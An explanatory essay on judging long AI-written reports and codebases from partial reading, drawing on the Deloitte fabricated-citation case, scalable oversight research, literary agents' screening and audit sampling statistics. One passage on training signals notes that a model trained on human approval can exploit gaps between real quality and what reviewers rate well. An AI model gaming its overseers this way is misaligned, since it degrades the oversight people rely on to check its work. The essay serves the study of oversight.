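# Judging Long Documents and Code from Partial Inspection

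## What partial inspection is and what it is asked to predict

Partial inspection means judging a long piece of work after reading only some of it. Literary agents judge novels from their opening pages, auditors judge a year of transactions from a selection of invoices, and programmers approve software changes after looking hardest at the files most likely to break. Language models have made the practice more common because they produce reports, codebases, proofs and books faster than anyone can read them.

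Suppose an AI system has written a 300-page report on how a government should run its welfare rules, and an official has to decide whether to accept it. Reading it all would take ten hours at two minutes a page, but she has one hour, enough for 30 pages. She can read an *excerpt*, a continuous passage such as pages 1 to 30, or a *random sample*, 30 pages picked by chance so that each page has a one-in-ten probability of being included. From either, she tries to predict the *whole verdict*, the judgment she would reach if she read all 300 pages with care.

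Reviewing work much shorter than 300 pages already takes a long time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, had professionals compare AI and human work on 220 realistic tasks from 44 occupations. Each comparison took over an hour. Software logged an average of 109 minutes the first time an expert graded a given task, against 404 minutes for a professional to do the task from scratch. GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals did, but the speedup fell to 1.12 times after adding the time to review each deliverable and to redo the work whenever the expert did not prefer the model's version. Newer models' work needs less redoing, but reviewing it still takes human time. By the same arithmetic, a model that never needed correction would speed up the job only about 3.6 times if an expert still spent 109 minutes on every deliverable.

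Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, see the same problem in software. They argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code.

### Three things a reader may want to predict

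The official may want to know the report's *average quality*, meaning whether the typical page is clear, competent and properly sourced. Every page provides some evidence of this, so she can learn a fair amount from 30 pages.

She may instead want to know whether the report contains *one serious flaw*, a fault bad enough to change her decision by itself. Examples are an invented court judgment used to support the main recommendation or, in a codebase, a security hole in one file. She may read 299 good pages and find no sign of the flaw on the remaining page.

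Or she may care about a *whole-level property*, a quality that belongs to no single passage, such as a novel's plot, a program's architecture or the validity of a long argument. A reader cannot tell from any single page whether the recommendation on page 290 follows from the evidence in the preceding chapters. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes this problem in software, where a user asks for a program in plain language and receives a complete system. Reviewing a large codebase takes expertise, and faults in the code easily distract the reviewer from whether the system does what the user wanted.

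Two parties can agree that a report contains bad references and still disagree about how much those references should count in judging the whole, as Deloitte and the Australian government did. In July 2025 the government published a 237-page review of its welfare compliance system by the consulting firm. According to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025), the review cited academic works that do not exist and contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. (A month later Fortune (2025) covered similar allegations about a Deloitte report for a government in Canada.) Deloitte corrected the text and maintained that its findings and recommendations stood. In letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations has since released, a deputy secretary wrote that the errors risked undermining the "substance and credibility" of the analysis, and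 asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of about A$97,600.

### Local and relational flaws

A *local flaw* is a fault visible to someone who reads only the passage that contains it. The invented references in the Deloitte review are local. Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher, read one passage that credited a law professor with a book outside her field and knew at once that something was wrong. According to a journalist's enquiry to the department, that book appeared on pages 52, 58, 73, 78 and 88, and a second nonexistent book by the same professor appeared on page 53. An official who read pages 1 to 30 would have seen none of these references. Thirty pages drawn at random would have had a slightly better than even chance of including at least one of the six.

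She might still have missed it. Rudge knew the professor's work, but most readers would have seen an ordinary footnote. "Local" describes where the evidence sits in the document, and some local flaws take a lot of work to confirm. According to the same enquiry, the review cited a real law article under the wrong title to support a point about software architecture, when the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. A reader could suspect that problem from one page of the report, but would have to find the article to confirm it.

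A *relational flaw* is visible only to someone who compares two or more distant passages. Suppose page 40 of the official's report lists 12,000 people in a pilot programme, but the savings calculation on page 260 uses 21,000. Neither page looks wrong on its own. No run of 30 consecutive pages contains both, and only about 1% of random 30-page samples do.

Contradictions of this kind are well documented in AI-written fiction. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, asked a range of models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used another model to search the results for contradictions, quoting both halves of each. In one example a hospital file names a patient as Michael Johnson and his identity card names him as Robert Wilson. For six of the seven kinds of contradiction whose positions they tabulated, the two halves lay on average 23% to 31% of the story apart. In a 300-page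 report that would be 70 to 90 pages. (Slips in narrative perspective were the exception, at under 5%, and an excerpt could well catch those.)

The rates suggest that the official has reason to worry, though scaling them to her report is a guess because a policy report is not a short story. GPT-5, the most consistent of the 2025 models tested, produced about one detected contradiction per 90,000 words, roughly the length of her report. Most of the others produced several times as many. *ConWriter* (August 2026) still describes strong commercial models as prone to inconsistency over long stories, although some of the models tested there made fewer errors per word in stories four times as long.

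Once someone has found a relational flaw, it is easy to demonstrate by quoting the two passages side by side. The failure of a whole-level property is rarely so quick to prove, and two careful readers can finish the same report and disagree about whether its argument is coherent.

### Correlation and detection

Two measures help show whether reading 30 pages works. The first is the *correlation*, across many works, between verdicts on the part and verdicts on the whole. It runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 1 means that works that score well on 30 pages also score well on a full reading. The second is *detection probability*, the probability that an inspection finds at least one flaw when flaws are present. It depends on opening the right page and on the *catch rate*, the probability that a reader notices a flaw in a passage she has read. If a 300-page work has a single flaw on one page,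 a random 30 pages will include it 10% of the time, and a reader with a catch rate of 70% will find it 7% of the time.

A method can do well on correlation and fail completely at detection. For example, the official might score ten 300-page reports from 1 to 10 after reading 30 pages of each. A colleague then reads all 3,000 pages and agrees with every score except the 8 for Report H. The colleague gives that report a 2 because it rests on an invented court judgment on page 212.

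| Report | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on 30 pages | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Whole verdict | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 10 |

The correlation is 0.81, which most researchers would consider strong, but the detection rate is zero out of one. If the official accepts every report that scores 8 or more, she accepts three, one of which is worthless.

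The rarer serious flaws are, the higher the correlation, even though the method is no better at finding them. Suppose that ordinary differences between reports give whole verdicts a standard deviation of 2 points, and that a serious flaw lowers the verdict by 5 points. Suppose also that the partial reading captures the ordinary differences perfectly but misses every flaw. The correlation is then 0.92 if 3% of reports have a serious flaw, and 0.97 if only 1% do.

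Rare, severe failures also occur in practice. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human's, about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, while the most common rating was acceptable but subpar. If an evaluation reported only a correlation, the catastrophic cases would barely affect the result.

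Conversely, a script that looks up every cited book in a library catalogue would very likely have caught Deloitte's invented titles, but it would be almost no help in judging which of two reports with genuine references is better.

### Why noisy ratings cap the correlation

Low correlations also need careful interpretation, because some of the shortfall comes from noise in the ratings themselves. A reader may give the same report a 6 on Monday and a 7 on Thursday, and different readers vary more (expert graders of the same GDPval deliverable agreed about 71% of the time). Statisticians measure this with *reliability*, the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects real differences between the works rather than error. It ranges from 0, where all the variation is error, to 1, where none of it is.

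A correlation is the tendency of two scores to rise and fall together, divided by the spread of each. If the errors in the two sets of ratings are unrelated, they add nothing to the shared movement, but they do widen both spreads. The result is a smaller number:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the part verdicts × reliability of the whole verdicts)

Suppose verdicts on 30 pages have a reliability of 0.6 and verdicts on the whole document have a reliability of 0.7. Even if the 30 pages predicted the whole perfectly, the observed correlation would on average be only about 0.65, the square root of 0.6 × 0.7. An observed correlation of 0.5 would therefore suggest a true correlation near 0.77. Averaging several readers raises this limit. With three independent readers for each verdict, the reliabilities rise to about 0.82 and 0.88, and the limit rises to about 0.85.

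This correction can make a method look better than it is. It assumes that the two sets of errors are independent, which is false when the same person reads 30 pages, forms an opinion and then reads the rest with that opinion in mind. The observed correlation then rises for reasons unrelated to how informative the pages were. The corrected figure also describes readers whose judgments have no noise, whereas the official has only her own noisy judgment from a single hour of reading, so the uncorrected figure is a more accurate guide for her decision.

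### Accepting an output and training a model

AI researchers treat the official's difficulty as a case of *scalable oversight*, the search for methods of supervising AI work that people cannot fully check unaided. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described the problem as a shortage of time. Ideally, a trainer would reward a system according to how happy a user would be after spending "a few hours looking at the result in detail", but doing this for every training example would take too long. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) emphasized skill, defining the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of what the task requires. Shortages of time and skill can look alike in practice. In one experiment, Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes with a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read,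 so that they had to depend on an unreliable AI assistant. The official could judge any page of her report competently, but she is short of time.

She needs a decision about one document, and industry has long made decisions of that form by *acceptance sampling*, which uses a random sample from a batch of goods to accept or reject the batch. The US military applied it to bullets in the Second World War, since testing every bullet would have left none to use. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* stresses that the main purpose is to decide whether the batch is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality. Documents differ from batches of bullets in that their pages can contradict one another. Bodkin and colleagues propose a related check for AI-written research. Independent auditors select a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who may not use AI help in answering.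 If nobody can explain the work, its development stops.

Sampling is also used to produce a *training signal*, the scores or comparisons from which a model learns which behaviour is better. If the official mistakenly accepts a report, the result is one bad report, but a mistake in the training signal can affect every report the model writes afterwards. Random errors tend to cancel over thousands of verdicts, but errors from blind spots do not. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues more generally that a model trained on human approval can exploit any difference between what is good and what people rate as good. If no reader ever compares page 40 with page 260, training does not directly push the model to make them consistent.

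Unlike the official, a trainer can read some reports in full and skip the rest. With 100 reports of 300 pages each and time for 3,000 pages, the trainer can read 30 pages of every report or all of ten reports. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* raises the second possibility when it asks whether a system could learn nearly as fast if it saw its reward on only a random 10% of its attempts. Reading ten reports in full gives a careful reader the chance to notice relational flaws and whole-level failures, but it leaves the other 90 unscored.

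In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to summarise novels by having people judge summaries of short sections, and then summaries of those summaries, without reading the books. Requiring a full reading for each judgment would have cost over 50 times as much. The resulting summaries covered important events but often missed the broader context.

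### Four positions

People disagree about how to judge a 300-page document in an hour. Some think a few pages are enough, because a competent reader can tell from them what the rest is like. Others would trust a part only if it was chosen at random, since a random sample lets the reader state the risk of being wrong. A stricter view is that someone has to read the whole document, because the most important faults and merits may not show in any part. A fourth view is that the producer should deliver long work in a form that lets people check it piece by piece and rely on the combined results.

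## The case that a few pages are enough

Literary agents, who sell writers' books to publishers for a commission, turn down most novels after reading only the opening pages. They receive more unsolicited manuscripts, known as the *slush pile*, than anyone could read in full. Some agents also argue that reading further would rarely change their minds.

In *The First Five Pages* (2000), the New York agent Noah Lukeman argues at book length that a few pages are enough to judge a writer's technique. He had evaluated more than ten thousand manuscripts in a few years and found writers everywhere making the same mistakes. He assumes that a writer who leaves one unnecessary line of dialogue on page 1 will probably leave one on every page that follows. An agent, he says, is like a master musician, who can judge another player's technique in five seconds. He claims only that five pages can show whether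 a manuscript is competent enough to deserve an artistic judgment, and he thinks 99% of unsolicited manuscripts are not.

This is plausible because even ten pages contain a lot of evidence about a writer's sentences. In 3,000 words a writer makes hundreds of choices about phrasing and dialogue, mostly out of habit, and those habits are unlikely to change later. But the same ten pages contain one opening scene, very little plot and no ending.

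Lukeman admits that in rare cases the first five pages are awful and the rest is brilliant. He recommends a "three-check method" for new agents, in which an agent who finds the opening terrible looks again somewhere in the middle and once more towards the end. If one page in ten of an otherwise good novel is terrible, including the opening, the chance that two other pages picked independently are both terrible is only 1%. The method helps agents avoid rejecting good books with bad openings, but they can discover that a book with a fine opening is bad only by reading on.

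### Evidence from thin slices of behaviour

Psychologists have found that people can learn a surprising amount about someone from a short observation. *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992) combined 44 studies in which raters saw or heard no more than five minutes of a person's behaviour. Each study compared the ratings with a separate outcome, such as a supervisor's assessment of a therapist, students' opinions of a teacher, whether a patient had depression or whether a speaker was lying.

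Across 38 independent results the average correlation was 0.39. When two outcomes are equally common, that corresponds to guessing right about 70% of the time. The correlation was 0.47 for outcomes in social psychology, 0.41 for clinical outcomes and 0.31 for detecting lies. Longer observation made no significant difference: the average was 0.33 for clips under 30 seconds and 0.45 for clips of four to five minutes. Ambady and Rosenthal also compared their result with studies that used interviews, psychological tests or long acquaintance to predict similar outcomes, and found a median correlation of 0.31. (The short clips held up well partly because the longer methods were not very good either.)

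Some later results were stronger. In a 1993 study by the same two psychologists, ratings of teachers' nonverbal behaviour in brief clips correlated 0.76 with the ratings the teachers received from their students, according to figures reproduced in Lumen Learning's *Initial Impression Formation*.

An agent should be careful about applying these numbers to its own judgments, because the typical study averaged the ratings of many people, with a median of 37 raters, and averaging removes most of the noise. If one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.2, the average of 37 such raters has a reliability of 0.90, and a correlation of 0.39 for the group implies only about 0.18 for one rater working alone. An agent usually works alone, though it has far more practice than the untrained raters in these studies.

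The raters were also judging people, mostly from faces, bodies and voices. When they had only a transcript, the correlation was 0.29. Ambady and Rosenthal thought short observations worked best for visible, emotional qualities such as warmth or dominance. They expected intelligence and persistence to be harder to judge, and a writer probably needs both to finish a good novel.

Later researchers have also questioned the finding that length makes no difference. Murphy and Hall (2021) point out in *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses* that the 1992 analysis compared short clips in some studies with longer clips in others, and those studies also differed in their participants and in what they predicted. A better test takes clips of different lengths from the same recordings. *Predictive Validity of Thin-Slice Nonverbal Behavior from Social Interactions* did this with five-minute videos and six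 behaviours. One-minute clips predicted other variables somewhat less well than the full videos did, but for five of the six behaviours, the first two minutes lost relatively little predictive power.

Other studies in Murphy and Hall's review were less encouraging. Short clips represented the whole interaction well for behaviours that people keep up throughout, such as looking at the other person, and poorly for speaking time, which varied from minute to minute. In one study of mothers playing with their deaf children, three-minute clips gave a misleading picture of the 18-minute session. Clips from the middle generally represented an interaction better than clips from the beginning, which is awkward for agents because they read the beginning. (In medical visits and technical support calls, though, the first minute or two was important for predicting how patients and customers felt afterwards.)

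If the analogy with books holds, it supports Lukeman's claim about technique, since a writer usually keeps the same prose style throughout a book. It gives much less reason to think that an opening predicts the plot. Experiments in which readers rate both fragments and whole novels are a more direct test.

### Why "no" is quick and "yes" is slow

In *Why "No" Comes Quickly*, a 2011 post, the agent Rachelle Gardner explains that a few pages are enough to recognise a "no", while anything else becomes a "maybe" and takes much longer. Agents do not claim that they can accept a book on five pages. Gardner compares the process to shopping for clothes, where she can reject most of a rack at a glance but has to take anything promising to the fitting room.

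One commenter objected that some manuscripts must stay a "maybe" for a long time and then become a "no". That is correct, and it makes the rule more exact. A reader can reject a manuscript at any point but can accept it only after reaching the end. A novel needs good prose, a working plot and a satisfying ending, and a bad enough failure in any of them can be reason to reject it, so a reader who finds one on page 3 can stop there. Likewise, an invented court judgment on page 12 would be enough for the official to send back the 300-page report, but 30 clean pages would not be enough to accept it.

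This is a form of *staged screening*, in which a cheap test decides which cases get an expensive one. The agent's first decision is whether to ask for the rest of the manuscript. It makes sense to ask when

p × V > c

where p is the probability, judging by the sample, that she will want to represent the book, V is the value to her of a new client, and c is the cost of reading the full manuscript. If a client is worth as much to her as the time it takes to read 50 manuscripts, she should ask whenever p is above 2%.

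If the agent asks for a bad book at this stage, she loses some hours of reading and can still say no. If she turns away a good one, she loses a possible client but has thousands of other manuscripts to choose from, and the writer can try other agents. A mistaken "yes" at the final stage is worse, because she may work for months on a book that earns her no commission. It is therefore reasonable for her to reject manuscripts quickly but take her time before accepting one.

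A rejection therefore does not necessarily mean that the agent thinks the book is bad. In the example above, the agent rejects a manuscript with a 1% chance of success as well as one with no chance.

The official's situation is different because she has only one report. If she wrongly rejects it, her department has to commission another or do without. A wrong rejection does less harm when an AI system can write a replacement in minutes, but someone then has to read the replacement.

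### What happened to the manuscripts that passed

For years, the Nelson Literary Agency (2022), a US firm, has published counts of what it receives and reads. These counts give a rough idea of how often a promising sample leads to a promising book.

A query to the agency is mostly an excerpt, with a letter that describes the rest of the book. When the agency took queries by email, it required a one-page letter and the first ten pages of the manuscript, according to Freese in *New Literary Agent Alert*. The current form, QueryTracker's *Send a Query to Kristin Nelson at Nelson Literary Agency*, still requires a letter and ten pages, and now also includes a question about whether AI created any part of the book or query. Ten pages are about 3% of a 300-page novel, and Gardner says she needs a letter to judge whether she will like the story beyond the sample pages.

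| Year | Queries | Full manuscripts requested and read | Manuscripts offered representation by any agent | Share offered representation | New clients signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20,000+ | 442 | 110 | 25% | 14 |
| 2019 | 14,000+ | 354 | 127 | 36% | 14 |
| 2020 | 13,561 | 430 | 106 | 25% | 13 |
| 2021 | 13,932 | 353 | 111 | 31% | 3 |
| 2022 | 8,539 | 287 | 64 | 22% | 4 |

In 2020 the Nelson Literary Agency received 13,561 queries and read 430 full manuscripts, or one for every 32 queries. It signed one client for about every 1,000 queries. Its four agents could not have read every novel in full. At two minutes a page, 13,561 novels of 300 pages would have taken 135,610 hours, or 17 years of full-time work for each agent. Reading ten pages of every novel and all of the 430 requested manuscripts would have taken about 8,800 hours at the same pace. Agency staff also screen requested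 manuscripts for the agents, which adds a stage between the sample and the offer.

A good sample was thus followed by an offer in roughly a fifth to a third of cases, or slightly more in 2019. That rate is high compared with the slush pile as a whole, but most of the promising manuscripts still drew no offer from anyone, which fits the agents' view that a "yes" needs the whole book. Jet Reid Literary's *2020 query and request stats* (2021), by the New York agent Janet Reid, suggests what goes wrong. Reid received close to 2,000 queries in 2020 and requested 16 full manuscripts. Their most consistent flaw was in pacing and tension, which is hard to detect in ten pages. She almost always turned a book down if she was not wondering what would happen next by page 50.

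The offers are an imperfect measure of quality. An agent may decline a book she admires because she knows no editor who would buy it. The Nelson agency gained a client from at most 13 of the 106 manuscripts that drew offers in 2020, and it said in a reply to a reader that it turns down projects that other agents go on to sell. Reid had the same experience. Of the 16 manuscripts she requested, she turned down two that soon had publishing contracts and a third that won its writer another agent.

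The standard for requesting a manuscript also changes over time. Reid requested 118 manuscripts in 2017, 86 in 2018, 46 in 2019 and 16 in 2020. She changed agencies in late 2019, which reduced her queries, and she deliberately became pickier to clear a backlog. For almost five months of the pandemic, nearly nothing appealed to her, which she attributed to her own judgment rather than the manuscripts. The same ten pages would have had very different chances of a request in different years.

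In 2022 about 70% of Kristin Nelson's requests and 17% of her colleague Joanna MacKenzie's came from referrals, conferences or pitch events rather than the slush pile. Those writers had already passed some other filter, so the offer rate may overstate how much an agent can learn from ten pages.

### The missing data on rejected manuscripts

These figures cover only the manuscripts that passed. To know how well the sample works, the agency would also need to know how many rejected manuscripts deserved an offer, but it does not read those to the end.

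Assuming all 430 manuscripts the agency requested in 2020 came from queries, it rejected 13,131 others on the letter and ten pages. If just 1% of those were good enough to draw an offer, the screen missed 131 good manuscripts, more than the 106 the agency found. It would have missed over half of the good manuscripts even though a requested manuscript was 25 times as likely as a rejected one to be good. If the figure were 0.1%, the screen would have missed only 13. The agency's counts don't show which figure is closer.

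An agent's experience cannot settle the matter either. If 99% of slush is unpublishable, an agent who rejected every manuscript unread would be right 99% of the time. Agents do sometimes learn that a book they turned down has succeeded elsewhere, but good books that everyone turned down leave no trace. Agents get better feedback about their "maybe" pile, because they read those manuscripts through and find out which samples misled them. (Writers also know which pages agents will read and polish them accordingly, so some of the misleading samples are deliberate.)

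### The resubmission hoaxes

Several writers and journalists have submitted famous books under false names to try to expose wrong rejections. In 1975 Chuck Ross, a freelance writer, typed out 21 pages of *Steps*, a Jerzy Kosinski novel that had won the US National Book Award in 1969, and sent them to four publishers as the work of "Erik Demos". All four refused, including Random House, which had published the book, according to the Museum of Hoaxes' *Hoaxes Throughout History*.

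Kosinski suggested that Ross should have sent the entire text. According to Time's *Polish Joke*, Ross did so two years later, and everyone refused again. Time gives totals of 14 publishers and 13 agents. Macdonald (2006), in *The Thousand Injuries of Fortunato*, gives the same totals, with four publishers in the first round and ten publishers and all 13 agents in the second. Writer Beware's *The Ever-Popular Fake Submission Hoax (This Time Featuring Jane Austen)* also gives 14 publishers, but 26 agents. The figure of 13 agents is probably right, since two of the accounts agree on it.

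The second round makes the hoax poor evidence against reading excerpts, because recipients who had the whole book refused it too. Some may have read only the beginning, and one agency replied that it had no time to read unsolicited fiction. But others seem to have read further. Houghton Mifflin, which published three of Kosinski's other novels, admired the style and compared it to Kosinski's, but complained that the book "doesn't add up to a satisfactory whole". An agent found it too fragmented to be a good commercial bet. These readers liked the sentences but rejected the book for problems with the whole, much as agents say they do with a "maybe". The refusals may also have been reasonable, since publishers don't have to like a novel just because it won a prize.

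In 2007 David Lassman, director of the Jane Austen Festival in Bath, tried the same thing with Austen. He sent out sample chapters of *Northanger Abbey*, *Persuasion* and *Pride and Prejudice*, each to four publishers and two agents, according to Jane Austen in Vermont's *Rejecting Jane* (2008). He used the name Alison Laydee and changed the titles and some characters' names. Of the 18 submissions, fifteen were rejected and three got no reply, according to Writer Beware. Only Alex Bowler, an assistant editor at Jonathan Cape, told him that the chapters were Austen's, advising him to compare his opening with that of *Pride and Prejudice*.

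Others had probably noticed. Poets & Writers' *Ye Olde Jane Austen Experiment Receives Predictable Response* reports that, according to a spokesman for the agency Christopher Little, its internal notes had recorded similarities to published work and staff had discussed possible plagiarism. The agency had still sent a standard rejection. A year earlier, after the Sunday Times ran a similar test with opening chapters by V. S. Naipaul and Stanley Middleton, Macdonald had pointed out that editors send the same printed slip whether they hate a book, love it but have no room on the list, publish only horror, or recognise the theft.

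Writer Beware adds that Lassman sent some packages to publishers that accept submissions only through agents, and that in one letter he offered *Northanger Abbey* as a "Regency Romance" while wondering whether the genre existed. Nineteenth-century prose is also hard to sell as a new novel by an unknown writer.

Eighteen refusals would not be surprising in any case. If each recipient had a 3% chance of asking for more, roughly the Nelson agency's rate, an ordinary submission would have a 58% chance of being refused all 18 times. If each recipient had a 9% chance of asking for more, the chance of 18 refusals would still be 18%.

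A better test would be for an agency to have someone read 100 randomly chosen rejected manuscripts to the end, without knowing they had been rejected. At ten hours each, that would take 1,000 hours. If 1% of the rejected books deserved an offer, there would be a 37% chance of finding none among the 100, so the agency would need several hundred readings for a useful estimate. An agency that already receives more good books than it can represent has little reason to pay for that much reading.

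## The case for a random sample with a stated risk

Literary agents have little reason to check a random sample of the submissions they rejected, but financial auditors routinely do something similar. A large company may record millions of transactions in a year, and its auditor checks a small fraction of them before saying whether the accounts as a whole are free of serious error. She can justify that opinion by explaining how she chose the transactions. If each one had a known chance of selection, she can calculate the risk that the sample led her to the wrong conclusion, and she can reduce that risk by checking a larger sample.

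### What auditing standards ask for

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for audits of listed companies, and its *AS 2315* covers sampling. Many other countries follow International Standard on Auditing 530. New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) issued its version of the current text as *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 530, Audit Sampling* (2026).

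The two bodies define *sampling risk* in nearly the same way, as the chance that an auditor who tests a sample will reach a different conclusion than if she had applied the same test to every item. She may accept accounts that contain a serious error, or reject accounts that do not. The PCAOB worries more about the first mistake, because an auditor who wrongly suspects an account will normally do more work and find that it was fine. Literary agents have more reason to worry about the second, because nobody follows up on their rejections.

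*Non-sampling risk* covers every other way of being wrong, such as choosing an unsuitable test or overlooking an error in a document that the auditor did examine. A larger sample does not reduce it. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who asks customers to confirm the debts recorded in the books will not learn about debts that the company failed to record. Similarly, the official with the 300-page report cannot find an omitted cost by reading more of its pages. The auditor can sample from a source that would include the missing items, such as shipping documents to check for unrecorded sales. The official could draw questions at random from her department's original brief and look for each answer in the report.

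Before drawing the sample, the auditor also sets a *tolerable misstatement*, the largest error an account can contain without making the financial statements materially wrong. She later compares this limit with the error she projects from the sample to the whole account. In another PCAOB example, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items, finds $3,000 of overstatement and projects $60,000 for all 1,000. If her limit were $50,000, the sample would be evidence that the account is materially misstated.

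The official can probably tolerate a clumsy paragraph on one page in twenty, but not a single invented court judgment behind the main recommendation. The PCAOB says auditors should individually examine items for which sampling risk is not justified, instead of sampling them. An example is an item that could exceed the tolerable misstatement by itself. The official should therefore read every page that supports the main recommendation, check the references on those pages, and sample from the rest.

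She should also be slow to dismiss an error as a one-off. The XRB allows an auditor to do so only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after extra work has shown with a high degree of certainty that the rest of the population is unaffected. By that standard, an author who corrects one invented reference and says the others are sound would still need to show that they are.

Both bodies also let auditors choose items by judgement, although the PCAOB expects such a sample to be about as large as an efficient statistical one, or larger. But an auditor who chooses by judgement cannot calculate the sampling risk, so stating the risk requires a random sample.

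### How likely a sample is to find a flaw

Suppose a share p of the pages are flawed and the official draws n pages at random. Each draw has a probability of 1 − p of landing on a clean page. If the draws are independent, all n land on clean pages with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This formula assumes that she could draw the same page twice. In practice she would set each page aside after reading it, which makes any flawed pages slightly more common among those that remain. For a report of N pages with K flawed ones, the exact formula is

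detection probability = 1 − (N − K)/N × (N − K − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − K − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

If one page in 300 is flawed and a reviewer draws 30 different pages at random, the probability of missing the flawed page is 299/300 × 298/299 × … × 270/271. This simplifies to 270/300, or 90%, so the detection probability is 10%.

| Flawed pages out of 300 | Detection with 30 pages, simple formula | Detection with 30 pages, exact | Pages needed for 95% detection |
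|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 10% | 285 |
| 3 | 26% | 27% | 189 |
| 10 | 64% | 66% | 77 |

An hour of random reading is thus a reasonable way to discover that a report is full of errors, but a poor way to find one bad page. The figures hold only if she notices every flaw she reads. If she catches 70% of them, the 66% falls to about 52%. The figures also don't cover relational flaws.

### What a clean sample shows

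Now suppose she reads her 30 random pages and finds nothing wrong. To see how bad the report could still be, she can calculate the flaw rate that would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 9.5%, so she can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one page in ten is flawed. The exact calculation for a 300-page report gives a slightly lower limit of 27 flawed pages.

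Statisticians have a shortcut for this called the *rule of three*. After n clean items, the upper limit on the flaw rate is about 3/n. This follows because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the equation reduces to np = 3. Thirty clean pages give a limit of 10%, and 300 clean pages from a much longer document would give 1%.

A PCAOB example fits the rule. If an auditor can tolerate a 5% rate of departures from a company's control procedures and finds none in 60 items, she may conclude that the sampling risk is acceptably low. At a true rate of 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no departures only 4.6% of the time. If she finds two or more, she may conclude that the risk is too high. That is also sensible, because at the same true rate the sample would contain two or fewer 42% of the time.

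The length of the document hardly affects this risk. If exactly 5% of pages are flawed, the chance that sixty random pages are all clean is 3.2% in a 300-page report, 4.5% in a 3,000-page report and at most 4.6% in any longer one. People who judge AI output can therefore check the flaw rate of a huge codebase with about the same effort as that of a small one. Length matters much more when they need to find a single flaw, because sixty random pages have a 20% chance of including the only bad page in 300 but a 2% chance of including the only one in 3,000.

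Auditors can often get by with fewer than 60 items because they have other evidence. The PCAOB describes a simple model in which a serious error goes unnoticed only if several safeguards all fail:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × risk that other tests miss it × risk that the sample misses it

Suppose the auditor wants an overall risk of 5% and sets inherent risk at 1, the worst case. She thinks the company's own controls would miss a serious error half the time and her other tests would miss it 30% of the time. She can then accept a 0.05/(0.5 × 0.3), or 33%, risk that the sample misses it too, and 22 clean items are enough to rule out a 5% error rate at that level of risk. The official could also draw fewer pages if a program had already looked up every reference. The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and the PCAOB cautions that the model leaves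 out some factors.

### Sampling by importance

An auditor who draws invoices with equal probability is as likely to check one for $1,000 as one for $100,000. *Monetary-unit sampling* draws dollars instead. The auditor treats a balance of $10 million as ten million separate dollars, picks some at random and examines the whole invoice that each one belongs to. The $100,000 invoice is then 100 times as likely to be picked on any draw. Over 60 draws, it has a 45% chance of being picked, against 0.6% for the $1,000 invoice.

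Suppose she can tolerate $500,000 of overstatement, which is 5% of the balance, and will accept a 5% risk of missing that much. By the rule of three, she needs to draw 3/0.05, or 60, dollars. If $500,000 of the balance is fictitious, each draw has a 95% chance of missing it, and the chance that all 60 miss it is 4.6%. With independent draws, this chance is the same whether the false money is in five invoices or five thousand. If the false money comes from inflated amounts on genuine invoices, she is more likely to find it, because drawing any dollar on an inflated invoice leads her to the error.

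Pages have no dollar value, but the official can still sample them in a similar way. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes the general method, which is to sample each item with a probability proportional to the largest error it could contain. In financial auditing, that maximum error is the item's recorded dollar value. In a report, it could be the harm a passage would do if it were wrong.

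Suppose the official decides that 30 pages of calculations and recommendations carry 60% of the report's importance and the other 270 pages carry 40%. She makes 30 random draws in proportion to those weights. A flawed page in the important group now has a 45% chance of being selected, up from 10% with equal weights, while a flawed page elsewhere has about a 4% chance. If she finds no flaws in the pages she draws, she can be 95% confident that flawed pages carry less than about 10% of the report's total importance.

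The weakness is that the official has to guess each page's weight from a table of contents, whereas an auditor takes the size of an invoice from the books. The official's stated risk is only as meaningful as her guess. If she gives the footnotes almost no weight, she will almost never check them, and an invented court judgment could easily be in a footnote. Monetary-unit sampling has a similar weakness with understated items, since a large debt that the company recorded as a small one is unlikely to be drawn. The official should at least give every page some weight.

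### Why thirty pages in a row are worth less

The formulas so far apply to pages drawn separately from all over the report, not to an excerpt. Auditors call the equivalent of an excerpt block selection, and they are wary of it. The XRB says a block of neighbouring items can rarely support conclusions about a whole population, because items in a sequence tend to resemble one another and differ from items elsewhere. The same is likely true of a report, where one chapter may rest on good data and the next on bad.

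The *design effect* measures how much information this resemblance costs. Suppose the official scores m pages, each score has variance σ², and any two pages in the same run have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the total is mσ² from the pages themselves plus m(m − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average score:

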